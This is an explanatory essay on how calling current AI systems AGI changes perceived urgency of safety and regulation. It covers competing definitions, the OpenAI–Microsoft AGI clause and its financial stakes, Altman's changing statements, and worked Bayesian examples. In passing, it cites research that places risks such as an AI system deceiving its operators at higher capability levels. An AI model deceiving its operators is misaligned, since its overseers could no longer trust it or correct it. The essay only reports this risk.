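# How calling current AI systems AGI changes the perceived urgency of safety and regulation

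## What AGI means and what a declaration of it claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth and level of ability of a human. Narrow AI, by contrast, performs one task or a fixed set of them, such as playing chess or translating text. For most of its history, the term AGI referred to something that did not yet exist, and some people concerned about AI have treated its arrival as the point at which extreme risks would begin. Since 2023, however, some researchers and company leaders have declared that existing systems qualify. Such a declaration may change how urgent safety work and regulation seem to the people who hear it, even though the systems themselves have not changed. Its effect depends partly on what those people take AGI to mean, and there is no agreed definition.

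### Definitions of AGI

Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student. The paper soon fell into obscurity, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined the term again in the early 2000s for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. They wanted a name for systems that could handle many kinds of problem, including ones their builders had not foreseen. Legg has since described AGI as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. As Kahn points out, this leaves open which things and which people, and most later definitions are attempts to fill those gaps.

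OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in economic terms. Its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system that needs a person to direct it would not be AGI, however well it answered questions. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and the company's contract with Microsoft reportedly contained a different threshold, $100 billion in profits.

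In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind propose a scale instead of a single threshold. They rate systems on generality (the range of non-physical tasks they can handle) and performance (how well they do them). A general system is "Emerging" if it matches or slightly beats an unskilled person at most tasks. It is "Competent" at the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" when it outperforms everyone. The researchers placed the chatbots of 2023 at the Emerging level. They thought Competent AGI, which no public system had then reached, came closest to what most earlier writers had meant by AGI, and considered the bar in OpenAI's Charter much higher, nearer to Virtuoso.

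*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI system as AGI once it equals or surpasses the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides general intelligence into ten domains worth 10% each, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory storage. The domains draw on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an account of human cognitive abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. A score of 100% means AGI. The definition leaves out physical skills and economic value.

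Generality alone is the easiest standard to meet. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 essay for the magazine Noema, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the leading chatbots of the day already met it.

Whether GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, counts as AGI depends on the definition. It was AGI if generality is the only requirement. On the DeepMind scale it was at most an early stage of AGI, since ChatGPT was at the Emerging level. It fell far short of the standard of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it 27%, with zero for on-the-spot reasoning, long-term memory storage, and visual and auditory processing. GPT-5 reached 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but still scored zero for long-term memory storage.

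It is less clear whether such models meet the Charter's definition. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested a typical claim that AGI has arrived against several families of definitions and left the economic one undecided, for lack of evidence that AI had replaced workers across the economy. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, thought the models of early 2026 plainly failed the economic definition, because meeting it would require employers to prefer an AI to a person for almost any job.

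### The lack of an accepted test

Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no test for AGI, since they could not yet specify which tasks should count or what share of them a system would have to pass. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later DeepMind paper, proposes giving an AI system and a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education the same tasks under the same conditions. Evaluators would then plot where the system falls in the human distribution for each of ten cognitive faculties. But Burnell and colleagues judged existing benchmarks insufficient for this, with large gaps in attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking).

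In September 2026, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI declared that AGI was here, although there was still no generally accepted test for AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither specified a definition.

Aguilera Briones argues that more capable systems will not end the dispute by themselves, because the definitions measure different things, including output on tasks, the effect on labour, the breadth of a cognitive profile, and how efficiently a system learns something new. A test can therefore settle the question only for people who agreed in advance on what passing it would mean. Recent experience with the ARC-AGI puzzles supports this. The computer scientist François Chollet designed them to be easy for people and hard for machines that rely on what they have already learned, and in 2025 the best competition entry solved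 only 24% of the private set in the second version. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did far better in September 2026 on a third and more demanding version. Yet the ARC Prize, which runs the puzzles, cautions that even near-perfect scores on that version would not prove AGI.

### Arguments that AGI is already here

Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, point to the range of topics, tasks, languages and types of data that language models can handle. They especially emphasize "instructability", the ability to take on a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt. Earlier systems did only the tasks their engineers had planned for, whereas users could ask a language model for almost anything they could put into words. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concede that the models invented citations and got simple arithmetic wrong. They compare the models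 to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though every later computer is faster and more reliable.

Morris and colleagues reply that generality has to come with adequate performance, so a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, is not yet general enough. Gary Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, was blunter and placed Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay in a long line of breathless predictions about AGI. The objection about reliability was strong in 2023 but weakens as models make fewer mistakes, so it challenges the date Agüera y Arcas and Norvig chose more than their criterion. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article, reports Agüera y Arcas restating his view that AGI came with language, and contrasts it with the view of Joscha Bach,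 another early AGI researcher. Bach holds that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet or use so much computing power, an objection that higher test scores do not answer.

In early February 2026, Nature published an invited comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego. According to Erika Johnson, who described the comment for the university, the four compare language models with individual people and argue that if individual humans have general intelligence, current models do too. They take general intelligence to require abilities across many domains and real depth within them, but not perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like architecture or a body. On the last point, they give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and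 synthesised speech.

They assess the evidence in tiers of increasing difficulty, much as people judge one another. The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. For this tier, Johnson cites a March 2025 study from the same university in which judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judged that frontier models, the most capable available, had met every tier except the superhuman, which few people meet either.

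The main difficulty is inferring general competence from success on hard tests. Human abilities tend to come together, so an examiner who watches a candidate solve advanced physics problems can usually assume ordinary memory and judgement. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had warned that this inference fails for models, which developers often tune to the test. GPT-5's profile, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, suggests that it fails more widely. Chen and his co-authors could answer that intelligence need not have a human shape. That is a fair reply, but the less the shape matters, the less a comparison with an individual human shows about what a system can do.

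Later in February, an author who goes by Gordon posted *AGI is Here* on the forum LessWrong, a little over two weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. He tried to recall what he would have expected of AGI in 2018, before modern language models. It would be able to reason in novel ways, make plans, achieve goals (including some it set for itself), and attempt most tasks that a human can. He thought only the last of these was open to real debate, since the models could not, for example, make a sandwich, which he blamed on the software and robotics around them. He called the models "minimum viable AGI", meaning AI just general enough to deserve the label.

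Going back to an old expectation is a reasonable way to avoid raising the standard each time a machine meets it, although Gordon wrote this one down only in 2026. Several people who replied had the more basic objection that he used the models mostly for programming, where they were strongest, and that their competence dropped steeply elsewhere. According to Todd, models at about the same time could complete coding tasks of several hours at an expert level, but did worse than almost all people at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom.

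### What a declaration claims

The sentence "AGI has arrived" can be a technical claim about what a system can do, a historical claim that a milestone has been reached, or a practical claim about what people should do next. Speakers often make all three claims at once, but evidence for one may not support the others.

Tests can provide evidence about the technical claim only once the speaker has defined AGI. Without a definition, listeners supply their own. Kahn and Musser both observe that many people now conflate AGI with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at most intellectual work. According to Todd, only 10% of the public know what the letters AGI stand for. A speaker may therefore be right that a system is AGI under a modest definition, while much of the audience takes this as a far stronger claim.

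The historical claim is partly a matter of convention. When Agüera y Arcas and Norvig invoke ENIAC, they are predicting how people will see the models of 2023 decades later. Someone could accept every fact about those models and still choose a different starting point. Gordon himself allowed that the right moment might have come with earlier releases. A milestone can also pass with little notice. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test barely made the news.

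The practical claim depends on premises about danger that no definition of AGI contains. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and one that can conduct cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A government worried about either would do better to ask whether a system has that ability. Morris and colleagues connect their levels with risks, which differ greatly from level to level. They expect mainly human misuse and error below Expert, associate Expert AGI with job displacement, and see most of the extreme risks, such as a system deceiving its operators, at Virtuoso and above. AGI in the Noema sense belongs at the bottom of that scale and in the Charter sense near the top, so the same announcement could imply quite different precautions depending on which sense is meant.

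Those who say that AGI is here also draw different practical conclusions. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig want an open debate about who benefits and who is harmed, separate from the question of whether AGI exists. According to Johnson, Chen and his co-authors see an urgent need for shared governance, but they attribute it to the growing autonomy of AI systems, which they do not count as part of intelligence. Gordon hoped that the announcement itself would prompt people to act, and thought it was a good time to coordinate a pause in developing more capable systems.

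### Perceived urgency

Perceived urgency is how strongly people feel that someone must act now. It depends on how likely, severe and near they think a danger is, and on whether they think action would help. A person may regard an AI catastrophe as both likely and terrible but still feel little urgency, because they expect it in fifty years or think nobody could do anything about it.

Suppose a company starts calling its model AGI without changing the model. The model's ability to write malicious code and the defences against it stay the same, so any change in urgency must come from what people believe.

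Calling current systems AGI seems most likely to change beliefs about how near the danger is. Someone who expected AGI in 2040, with danger to follow, now has to decide whether the danger is already present or was never tied to AGI. The new label is compatible with either conclusion, but the first makes the danger seem more urgent and the second makes it seem less so. Beliefs about severity could also shift either way. A listener who equates AGI with superintelligence may think the stakes have grown, while one who learns that AGI is the chatbot they use for email may decide that AGI was never very dangerous.

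If a speaker knows more about a system than the audience does, as a developer's president would, then declaring it AGI is a kind of testimony, and listeners can reasonably revise their estimate of how likely harm is. But they are then responding to what the speaker seems to know about the system's abilities. If everyone already has the same information, the new name gives no reason to think harm more likely, although some people may think so anyway.

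Calling a system AGI has the least effect on whether action would work, except where a law or contract attaches consequences to the term. It could still affect whether people believe action would work, since some might conclude that it is too late for precautions and others that little time is left to take them.

The size of these effects has to be measured, and events outside experiments rarely isolate them because companies tend to talk about AGI when they have something new to show. Brockman and Huang made their statements around the release of Astra, so a person who became more worried that month may have been reacting to the model rather than to the term "AGI".

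## Contracts and investments that depend on the word AGI

From July 2019 to April 2026, OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, its largest outside investor, contained an AGI clause, which changed the two companies' rights or payments once OpenAI reached AGI. The companies rewrote the clause several times, but in each version OpenAI stood to gain and Microsoft stood to lose from a decision that an OpenAI system was AGI. People therefore had reason to wonder whether these commercial interests influenced what the companies' leaders said about how near AGI was.

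### The licence for "pre-AGI" technology

OpenAI (2019) presented its partnership with Microsoft as a way to pay for computing power. Microsoft would invest $1 billion, and OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them, so that OpenAI would not have to shift its focus to building a product. The deal did not cover AGI itself, and Greg Brockman, who wrote the announcement, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could choose whether to license any given technology.

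The 36-page contract stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and Microsoft. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's Charter. OpenAI's board had the power to declare AGI. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes OpenAI's description of the terms, under which a system that the board judged to be AGI fell outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial agreements. The technology writer M.G. Siegler adds that the board would have consulted Microsoft, but no outsider had to confirm its decision. Declaring AGI would not have triggered any payment, but Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's future models, which were a large part of what it was paying for.

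According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, the clause was meant to keep a technology that might change the world from ending up solely in the hands of one profit-driven company, and at the time "everyone laughed at" it. OpenAI also capped the profits its investors could take. In a July 2019 email that GeekWire found among the court documents, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and doubted that it was "terribly constraining". In 2023, the size of that cap became part of the definition of AGI.

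### The profit definition of 2023

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, and the two companies added a test called "Sufficient AGI". According to The Decoder, which drew on reporting by The Information, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that the company's AI could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to. For Microsoft alone, that maximum was $92 billion at the time. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes The Information's original December 2024 report, which put the total for the earliest investors at about $100 billion.

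The test required OpenAI's board to conclude only that the company's systems were capable of earning this money, even if they had not yet earned it. It was still up to OpenAI to declare AGI, but Microsoft, which had the most to lose, now had to approve the method the board used to reach its conclusion. Reports differ on how the new test related to the old one. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as an extra condition on top of outperforming humans at most valuable work, while the site's later article treats it as a separate provision. The earlier article also noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

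The threshold may also have risen every year. When Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in the Musk trial in May 2026, lawyers showed him a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. GeekWire reports that a footnote provided for a 20% annual increase starting in 2025. Four such increases would raise $92 billion to about $191 billion. If the AGI test followed the cap, as the matching figures suggest, AGI in the contractual sense became harder to reach each year for reasons unrelated to AI.

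Profits are also a poor measure of dangerous abilities. Someone who knew that OpenAI had not reached AGI under its contract could infer something about the company's commercial prospects, but almost nothing about whether its systems were dangerous.

### The expert panel and the end of the clause

In 2025 the clause became a bargaining tool. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure its for-profit arm before a possible stock market listing. According to The Decoder, Microsoft withheld consent while seeking to remove the clause and extend its own rights beyond 2030. OpenAI refused to give the clause up. One compromise under discussion was to replace AGI with superintelligence, which would have moved the threshold further into the future. Meanwhile, Altman was suggesting that AGI was near. Nadella dismissed this as "AGI hype" and said the real test would be 10% annual growth in the world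 economy.

OpenAI (2025) announced a settlement with Microsoft on 28 October. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Until then OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, which Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* put at roughly 20%. Microsoft would also keep its exclusive rights until AGI, including the right to host the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end on verification or in 2030, whichever came first, but its licence to models and products would last through 2032 even if they were AGI. A declaration before then could therefore no longer end Microsoft's access to the technology. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI on its own, which the earlier contract had reportedly forbidden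 until 2030.

Siegler considered the old arrangement a huge conflict of interest and the new one an improvement, but he doubted that a panel could define AGI when nobody else could. Transformer found it unclear how the panel would work or which definition it would use. The profit test relied on "maximum profits", but the October deal removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, so there was no longer a maximum to use as the threshold. In a joint statement in February 2026, which Willison quotes, the two companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed.

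Two months later they abandoned the process. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published identical new terms on 27 April. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models. As Quartz (2026) points out, Microsoft could now work out what the companies owed each other without assessing whether AGI existed.

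The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing reporting by The Information, gives the immediate reason for the new talks as OpenAI's plan to sell its products on Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft feared might breach their existing contract. The companies dropped the clause for reasons other than agreement about AGI, but a date and a sum of money are much easier to apply than a disputed concept. Reuters' column *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, published shortly before the change, draws a comparison with catastrophe bonds, whose investors are paid to take on the risk of a disaster such as a hurricane. Vague early versions led to bitter disputes, including a five-year legal fight over a 2008 hurricane, and later ones rely more on things anyone can measure, such as wind speed at a given place.

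### What an AGI finding could have been worth

The October 2025 terms make it possible to estimate how much money might have depended on the panel's verdict. The example below uses the reported 20% share, but the revenue, dates and payment schedule are assumptions.

Suppose that OpenAI earns $50 billion in 2029 and again in 2030. Its revenue was more than $20 billion in 2025, and by March 2026 it was making $2 billion a month, according to Al Jazeera's *Tech giant OpenAI files for US initial public offering*, so this assumes that revenue roughly doubles and then stays flat. Suppose also that the revenue share would otherwise run to the end of 2030, the date Microsoft (2025) had given for the earlier contract, and that the panel verifies AGI two years before that, at the end of 2028. OpenAI then avoids paying 20% of $50 billion for two years:

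0.20 × $50 billion × 2 = $20 billion

The saving would have come gradually, because under the October terms OpenAI would make its payments "over a longer period of time". The announcement gave no schedule. If OpenAI paid each year's share in five equal annual instalments, starting in the year it earned the revenue, the finding would have saved it the following amounts.

| Year | Saving if OpenAI paid each year's share at once | Saving if it paid in five instalments |
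|---|---|---|
| 2029 | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| 2030 | $10 billion | $4 billion |
| 2031 | 0 | $4 billion |
| 2032 | 0 | $4 billion |
| 2033 | 0 | $4 billion |
| 2034 | 0 | $2 billion |
| Total | $20 billion | $20 billion |

If it paid in instalments, OpenAI would have saved only $6 billion of the $20 billion by the end of 2030. It would also have continued paying instalments for 2028 and earlier years, assuming the finding did not cancel existing debts. Because money saved later is worth less, the full $20 billion saving would have been worth about $14.5 billion at the end of 2028, at a discount rate of 10% a year, compared with $17.4 billion if OpenAI had paid each year's share at the end of that year.

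These figures rise in proportion to revenue, so annual revenue of $100 billion would double them. They depend just as much on the end date. Sacra's *OpenAI 20% Revenue Share to Microsoft* reports that the October terms extended the revenue share to 2032. If so, the same finding would have spared OpenAI four years of payments, or $40 billion before discounting. Microsoft would have lost somewhat less than OpenAI gained, because it would have shared in the gain through its stake of about 27% in OpenAI. The calculation also leaves out the end of Microsoft's exclusive rights, which is harder to price.

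Under the April 2026 terms, the same finding would have saved OpenAI nothing, because its payments no longer depended on it. The cap on those payments may have given OpenAI much of the same benefit. Palyekar (2026), citing The Information, put the cap at $38 billion, a figure that Reuters could not immediately verify. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) forecasts that OpenAI will reach it around 2028. If so, OpenAI would owe little or nothing on its revenue for 2029 and 2030, regardless of any finding about AGI.

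### Amazon's conditional $35 billion

Amazon's investment in OpenAI may have created a different incentive, a payment to OpenAI for reaching AGI. On 25 February 2026, The Information reported, citing unnamed people, that Amazon planned to invest $15 billion immediately and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock market listing. Sharma relayed the report for Reuters in *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*, but Reuters could not immediately verify it. The companies were still negotiating the terms.

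They announced the deal two days later. GeekWire went through Amazon's filings with the US financial regulator and found that Amazon could buy the remaining $35 billion of shares at any time, but would have to buy them after a stock market listing or a "Mandatory Funding Event". Amazon would have five business days to buy the shares after a Mandatory Funding Event, which the public version of the filing doesn't define. The commitment expires on 31 December 2028, or earlier if the two companies terminate a separate collaboration agreement.

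The Verge and others speculated that the hidden milestone was AGI. However, Altman told CNBC on the day of the announcement, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI condition. Read literally, the remark rules out a deal that ends when AGI is reached, as early versions of the Microsoft licence would have, but the Amazon deal could still include a payment triggered by AGI. The companies reportedly discussed an AGI condition during the negotiations, but the evidence does not show that they signed one.

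If the milestone was AGI, OpenAI stood to receive $35 billion in investment for reaching it before the end of 2028, and Amazon had a reason to insist on a demanding definition. OpenAI's incentive would have weakened once it had another way to get the money. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a listing. According to GeekWire, Amazon had to buy all the remaining shares once OpenAI notified it of such a filing, within four weeks of the notice or five business days after the filing became public, whichever was later.

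### Whether the incentives made declarations less credible

A declaration is evidence that a system is AGI only to the extent that the speaker would be less likely to make it if it were false. As an invented example, suppose a company with nothing at stake would declare AGI in 80% of cases where its system met the definition and 20% of cases where it did not. Its declaration should then multiply a listener's odds that the system is AGI by four. If a large payment for declaring AGI raised those figures to 90% and 60%, the declaration should multiply the odds by only 1.5. A financial interest can therefore make a declaration weaker evidence without making it false or dishonest.

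By this reasoning, a formal declaration would have deserved the most suspicion under the 2019 terms, when OpenAI's board would have made a decision that benefited OpenAI. Microsoft's control over the method in 2023 and the independent panel in 2025 made it harder to profit from a false declaration. Neither change applied to interviews, where most talk of AGI took place.

Nadella's scepticism calls for the same caution. It may have reassured listeners to hear Microsoft's chief executive call AGI hype, but Microsoft could lose its licence, and later its share of OpenAI's revenue, if the people with the power to decide concluded that OpenAI had reached AGI. Both men's public views matched their companies' interests, but this does not show that money shaped those views. Altman may have been more impressed by the models than Nadella was, and the people who found companies to build a technology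 tend to be those who expect it to succeed quickly. An admission against Microsoft's own interest would have been much stronger evidence. If Microsoft had agreed that OpenAI had reached AGI while the revenue share depended on it, the concession would have been hard to explain except by what Microsoft had seen.

OpenAI also had reasons not to formally declare AGI. It relied on Microsoft for money and computing power, and Microsoft could veto changes to its structure. Mira Murati testified that in 2022, before she became chief technology officer, Altman told her OpenAI needed to reach $100 million in revenue to keep Microsoft investing. A board that declared AGI in those years would have shut out the company's main funder, so the lack of a formal declaration was weak evidence that AGI had not arrived.

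These incentives bear more on the claim that AGI exists than on the claim that it is dangerous, because the contract offered no financial reward for warnings. If anything, a company that hopes to sell AGI to the public has reason to describe it as both real and harmless. In late 2025, according to the Reuters column, Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI", and that people had not really noticed and the world had not changed much. A listener could discount the claim that OpenAI had built AGI because of the contract, and the claim that little had changed because OpenAI had a product to sell.

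It is less clear that many listeners discounted such statements. There is a case that they should have, but the reporting on the contracts does not measure how people actually weighed them. Most of the public do not know what the letters AGI stand for, so few people can have adjusted for a clause in a largely confidential contract. Regulators, investors and journalists are more likely to have done so.

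### Whether ending the clause made declarations cheaper

In September 2026, about five months after the clause ended, Brockman declared that AGI was here. The two events may be connected. While the clause was in force, a statement by OpenAI's president that the company had built AGI could have been used as evidence in a dispute worth billions of dollars. After it ended, OpenAI owed Microsoft the same amount whatever he said, so he could use the word more freely.

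Only the timing supports this explanation, and there is evidence against it. Altman made his podcast remark while the clause still applied, and OpenAI was still paying the revenue share the following April, so his words evidently did not count as the declaration that the contract required. After the October 2025 terms separated a formal finding from ordinary talk, a casual claim may already have had little consequence. The clause also cannot explain declarations by people it never bound, such as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig in 2023 or Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia was putting $30 billion into OpenAI. Brockman also had a new model to talk about in September, which could explain his remark. Without evidence such as an instruction to OpenAI's executives to avoid the word before April 2026, there is no way to tell whether he would have spoken differently under the old contract.

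Ending the clause also removed a reason to distrust Altman, because OpenAI no longer saved money if others accepted that it had reached AGI. But other commercial interests remained. On the day OpenAI announced its confidential filing for a listing, Altman published a list of goals that included giving "everyone on Earth a personal AGI". A company preparing to sell shares gains from seeming close to that goal, and this gain, unlike the revenue share, does not depend on a panel's approval.

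## How saying AGI has arrived can lower alarm

When Altman said in late 2025 that OpenAI had built AGI and that the world had not changed much, he gave listeners a reason to worry less about AI. People associate AGI with upheaval, such as mass unemployment or machines that nobody can control. When they hear that AGI has arrived and see daily life go on, they conclude either that the danger was exaggerated or that it belongs to a later milestone, usually superintelligence.

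People who decide that the danger was exaggerated now think it less likely, while those who expect it at a later milestone may think it as likely as before, but further away. Both groups feel less need to act now. If this happens with one milestone after another, the result is normalisation, where something once alarming comes to seem ordinary.

People who hear that AGI has arrived but see little change in daily life may conclude that the warnings about it were exaggerated. That conclusion can be wrong, because the speaker may mean something much weaker by "AGI" than the people who expected upheaval did. Some changes are also hard to see in daily life. People would notice if their neighbours lost their jobs, but most would not notice that a model had become good at finding security flaws until somebody used it in an attack.

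### Altman's statements from 2023 to 2026

Altman was at first one of the people warning about AI. In February 2023 he wrote in a blog post that "a misaligned superintelligent AGI could cause grievous harm to the world". Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence* notes that in May he urged the US Senate to regulate AI because "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

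Sam Altman's tone had changed by January 2024, when he said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that AGI might come fairly soon but "will change the world much less than we all think". In another conversation there, he predicted that the world would "freak out for two weeks" and then people would go back to their lives. He expected AGI to be a "surprisingly continuous thing", with each year's model much better than the last. VentureBeat noted that a board focused on the dangers of AGI had fired him two months earlier, and that most of its members had left after his return.

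At the New York Times' DealBook Summit on 4 December 2024, Altman guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and that "it will matter much less". Heath's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* quotes him as adding that many of the safety concerns OpenAI and others had raised "actually don't come at the AGI moment". He expected life to go on much as before, with somewhat faster growth, during a long transition to superintelligence. The notes to the Times' recording of the interview, *Sam Altman on the Future of A.I. and Society* (2024), describe AGI as "a machine that can do anything the human brain can do". A listener who understood AGI that way would have taken Altman to mean that even such a machine would matter less than people thought.

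In October 2025, Altman offered the Turing test as a precedent for how the world would react to AGI. The test is whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, and for decades it had seemed impossibly hard. In *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, an interview by two partners of the investment firm a16z, he said that once a machine passed it, the world "freaked out for like a week, two weeks" and then everything went on. One of the partners, Erik Torenberg, asked whether people should now be less convinced about AGI, since GPT-5 had fallen short of what some expected. Altman replied, "AGI will come. It'll go whooshing by," and said the world would change less than one would think it should.

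The comparison with the Turing test is weaker than it looks because few people had predicted a catastrophe when a machine passed the test. The calm that followed is therefore poor evidence about warnings that did predict one.

Two months later, Altman spoke of AGI as already built rather than still to come. In an interview published on 18 December, *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math* (Kantrowitz, 2025), he said that the field had gone wrong by never defining AGI. He proposed that everyone agree that it "kinda went whooshing by", as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. He said it had not changed the world that much, "or it will in the long term, but okay, fine ...". In making this proposal, he named no model and no test that a model had passed.

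Altman did not hold for long to his December claim that AGI had arrived. In a Forbes profile of February 2026, he said that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", but a few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, in The Verge, reported that he thought AGI would still require "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs". This gave anyone who had been reassured in December, believing that AGI had come and gone harmlessly, reason to reconsider.

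### The shift of alarm to superintelligence

After dealing with AGI in his December proposal, Altman suggested a test for superintelligence. A system would pass if it could do a better job as US president, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large laboratory than any person could, even one with AI to help. A year earlier, Heath had noticed that OpenAI's leaders seemed to be using "superintelligence" to mean what they used to call AGI.

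Altman could fairly reply that his gravest warning was always about something beyond the first AGI. In the 2023 blog post, he linked "grievous harm" to a *superintelligent* AGI, and Morris and colleagues, writing the same year, also placed most extreme risks well above the level they considered closest to the usual meaning of AGI. But in the same post, as Beebom quotes it, Altman also warned that AGI would bring a serious risk of misuse. That warning can't be put off until superintelligence arrives, because criminals could do a great deal of damage without it.

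The level of AI capability that alarms people affects what they want from regulators. In the October interview, Altman said that most regulation probably had a lot of downside, and that only "extremely superhuman" models deserved very careful safety testing. Ben Horowitz, the firm's co-founder, thought governments should wait until such a model existed or was at least close. He said falling behind China would be much more dangerous than failing to regulate something nobody yet knew how to do, and Altman agreed. On this view, AGI by itself calls for no new rules, although Altman had asked senators for regulation two and a half years earlier.

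A later milestone postpones alarm only while it seems distant, and superintelligence soon stopped seeming distant. *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI* (Angelo, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Altman expected AI to do a chief executive's work better than he could before long, which is close to one part of his own test. *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, 2026) reports that by August leading figures in the industry were talking about the singularity, the point at which machines begin to accelerate their own development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had placed the world in its "foothills", even though Google's leaders were describing AGI as within reach but not yet achieved.

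The same sequence could happen with superintelligence. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that AGI was a useful term while all versions of it were far off, but stopped being useful once real systems met some definitions and fell well short of others. She thinks superintelligence is just as fuzzy but still remote enough to be useful. If she is right, that term will presumably fail in the same way as systems approach it. Toner advises anyone predicting a sudden change to name the development that would cause it, such as fully automated AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. A company could not make such a warning seem out of date by calling its latest model AGI.

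### What a quiet period can show

How much a listener should relax after a quiet period depends on what kind of system the speaker called AGI. The example below uses invented numbers to show how large the difference can be.

Suppose a listener thinks the warnings about AGI have a 30% chance of being right. If they are right, a system of the kind they describe has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. If they are wrong, the chance is 2%. A company then says it has built AGI, and a year passes without a catastrophe.

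If the declared system really is the kind that the warnings described, a quiet year had a 50% chance of happening if they were right and a 98% chance if they were wrong. Bayes' rule, which weighs each possibility by how strongly it predicted what happened, gives the listener's new confidence in the warnings:

(0.30 × 0.50) / (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.98) = 0.150 / 0.836 ≈ 18%

Now suppose that the company has applied the word to a weaker system, with a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe if the warnings are right and a 2% chance if they are wrong. A quiet year was then very likely in either case:

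(0.30 × 0.97) / (0.30 × 0.97 + 0.70 × 0.98) = 0.291 / 0.977 ≈ 30%

The listener has learned almost nothing about the warnings from a quiet year with the weaker system. Much false reassurance comes from lowering one's confidence in the warnings to 18% anyway, because the company called that system "AGI", the, same term used in the warnings.

In practice, few listeners will be sure which kind of system they are dealing with. The table adds a listener who thinks the two kinds are equally likely, and shows what happens if five years pass quietly instead of one. The calculations assume that the system does not change and that each year's risk is independent of the last.

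| What the listener thinks the declared system is | Confidence in the warnings after one quiet year | After five quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| The kind the warnings described | 18% | 1% |
| Equally likely to be either kind | 24% | 17% |
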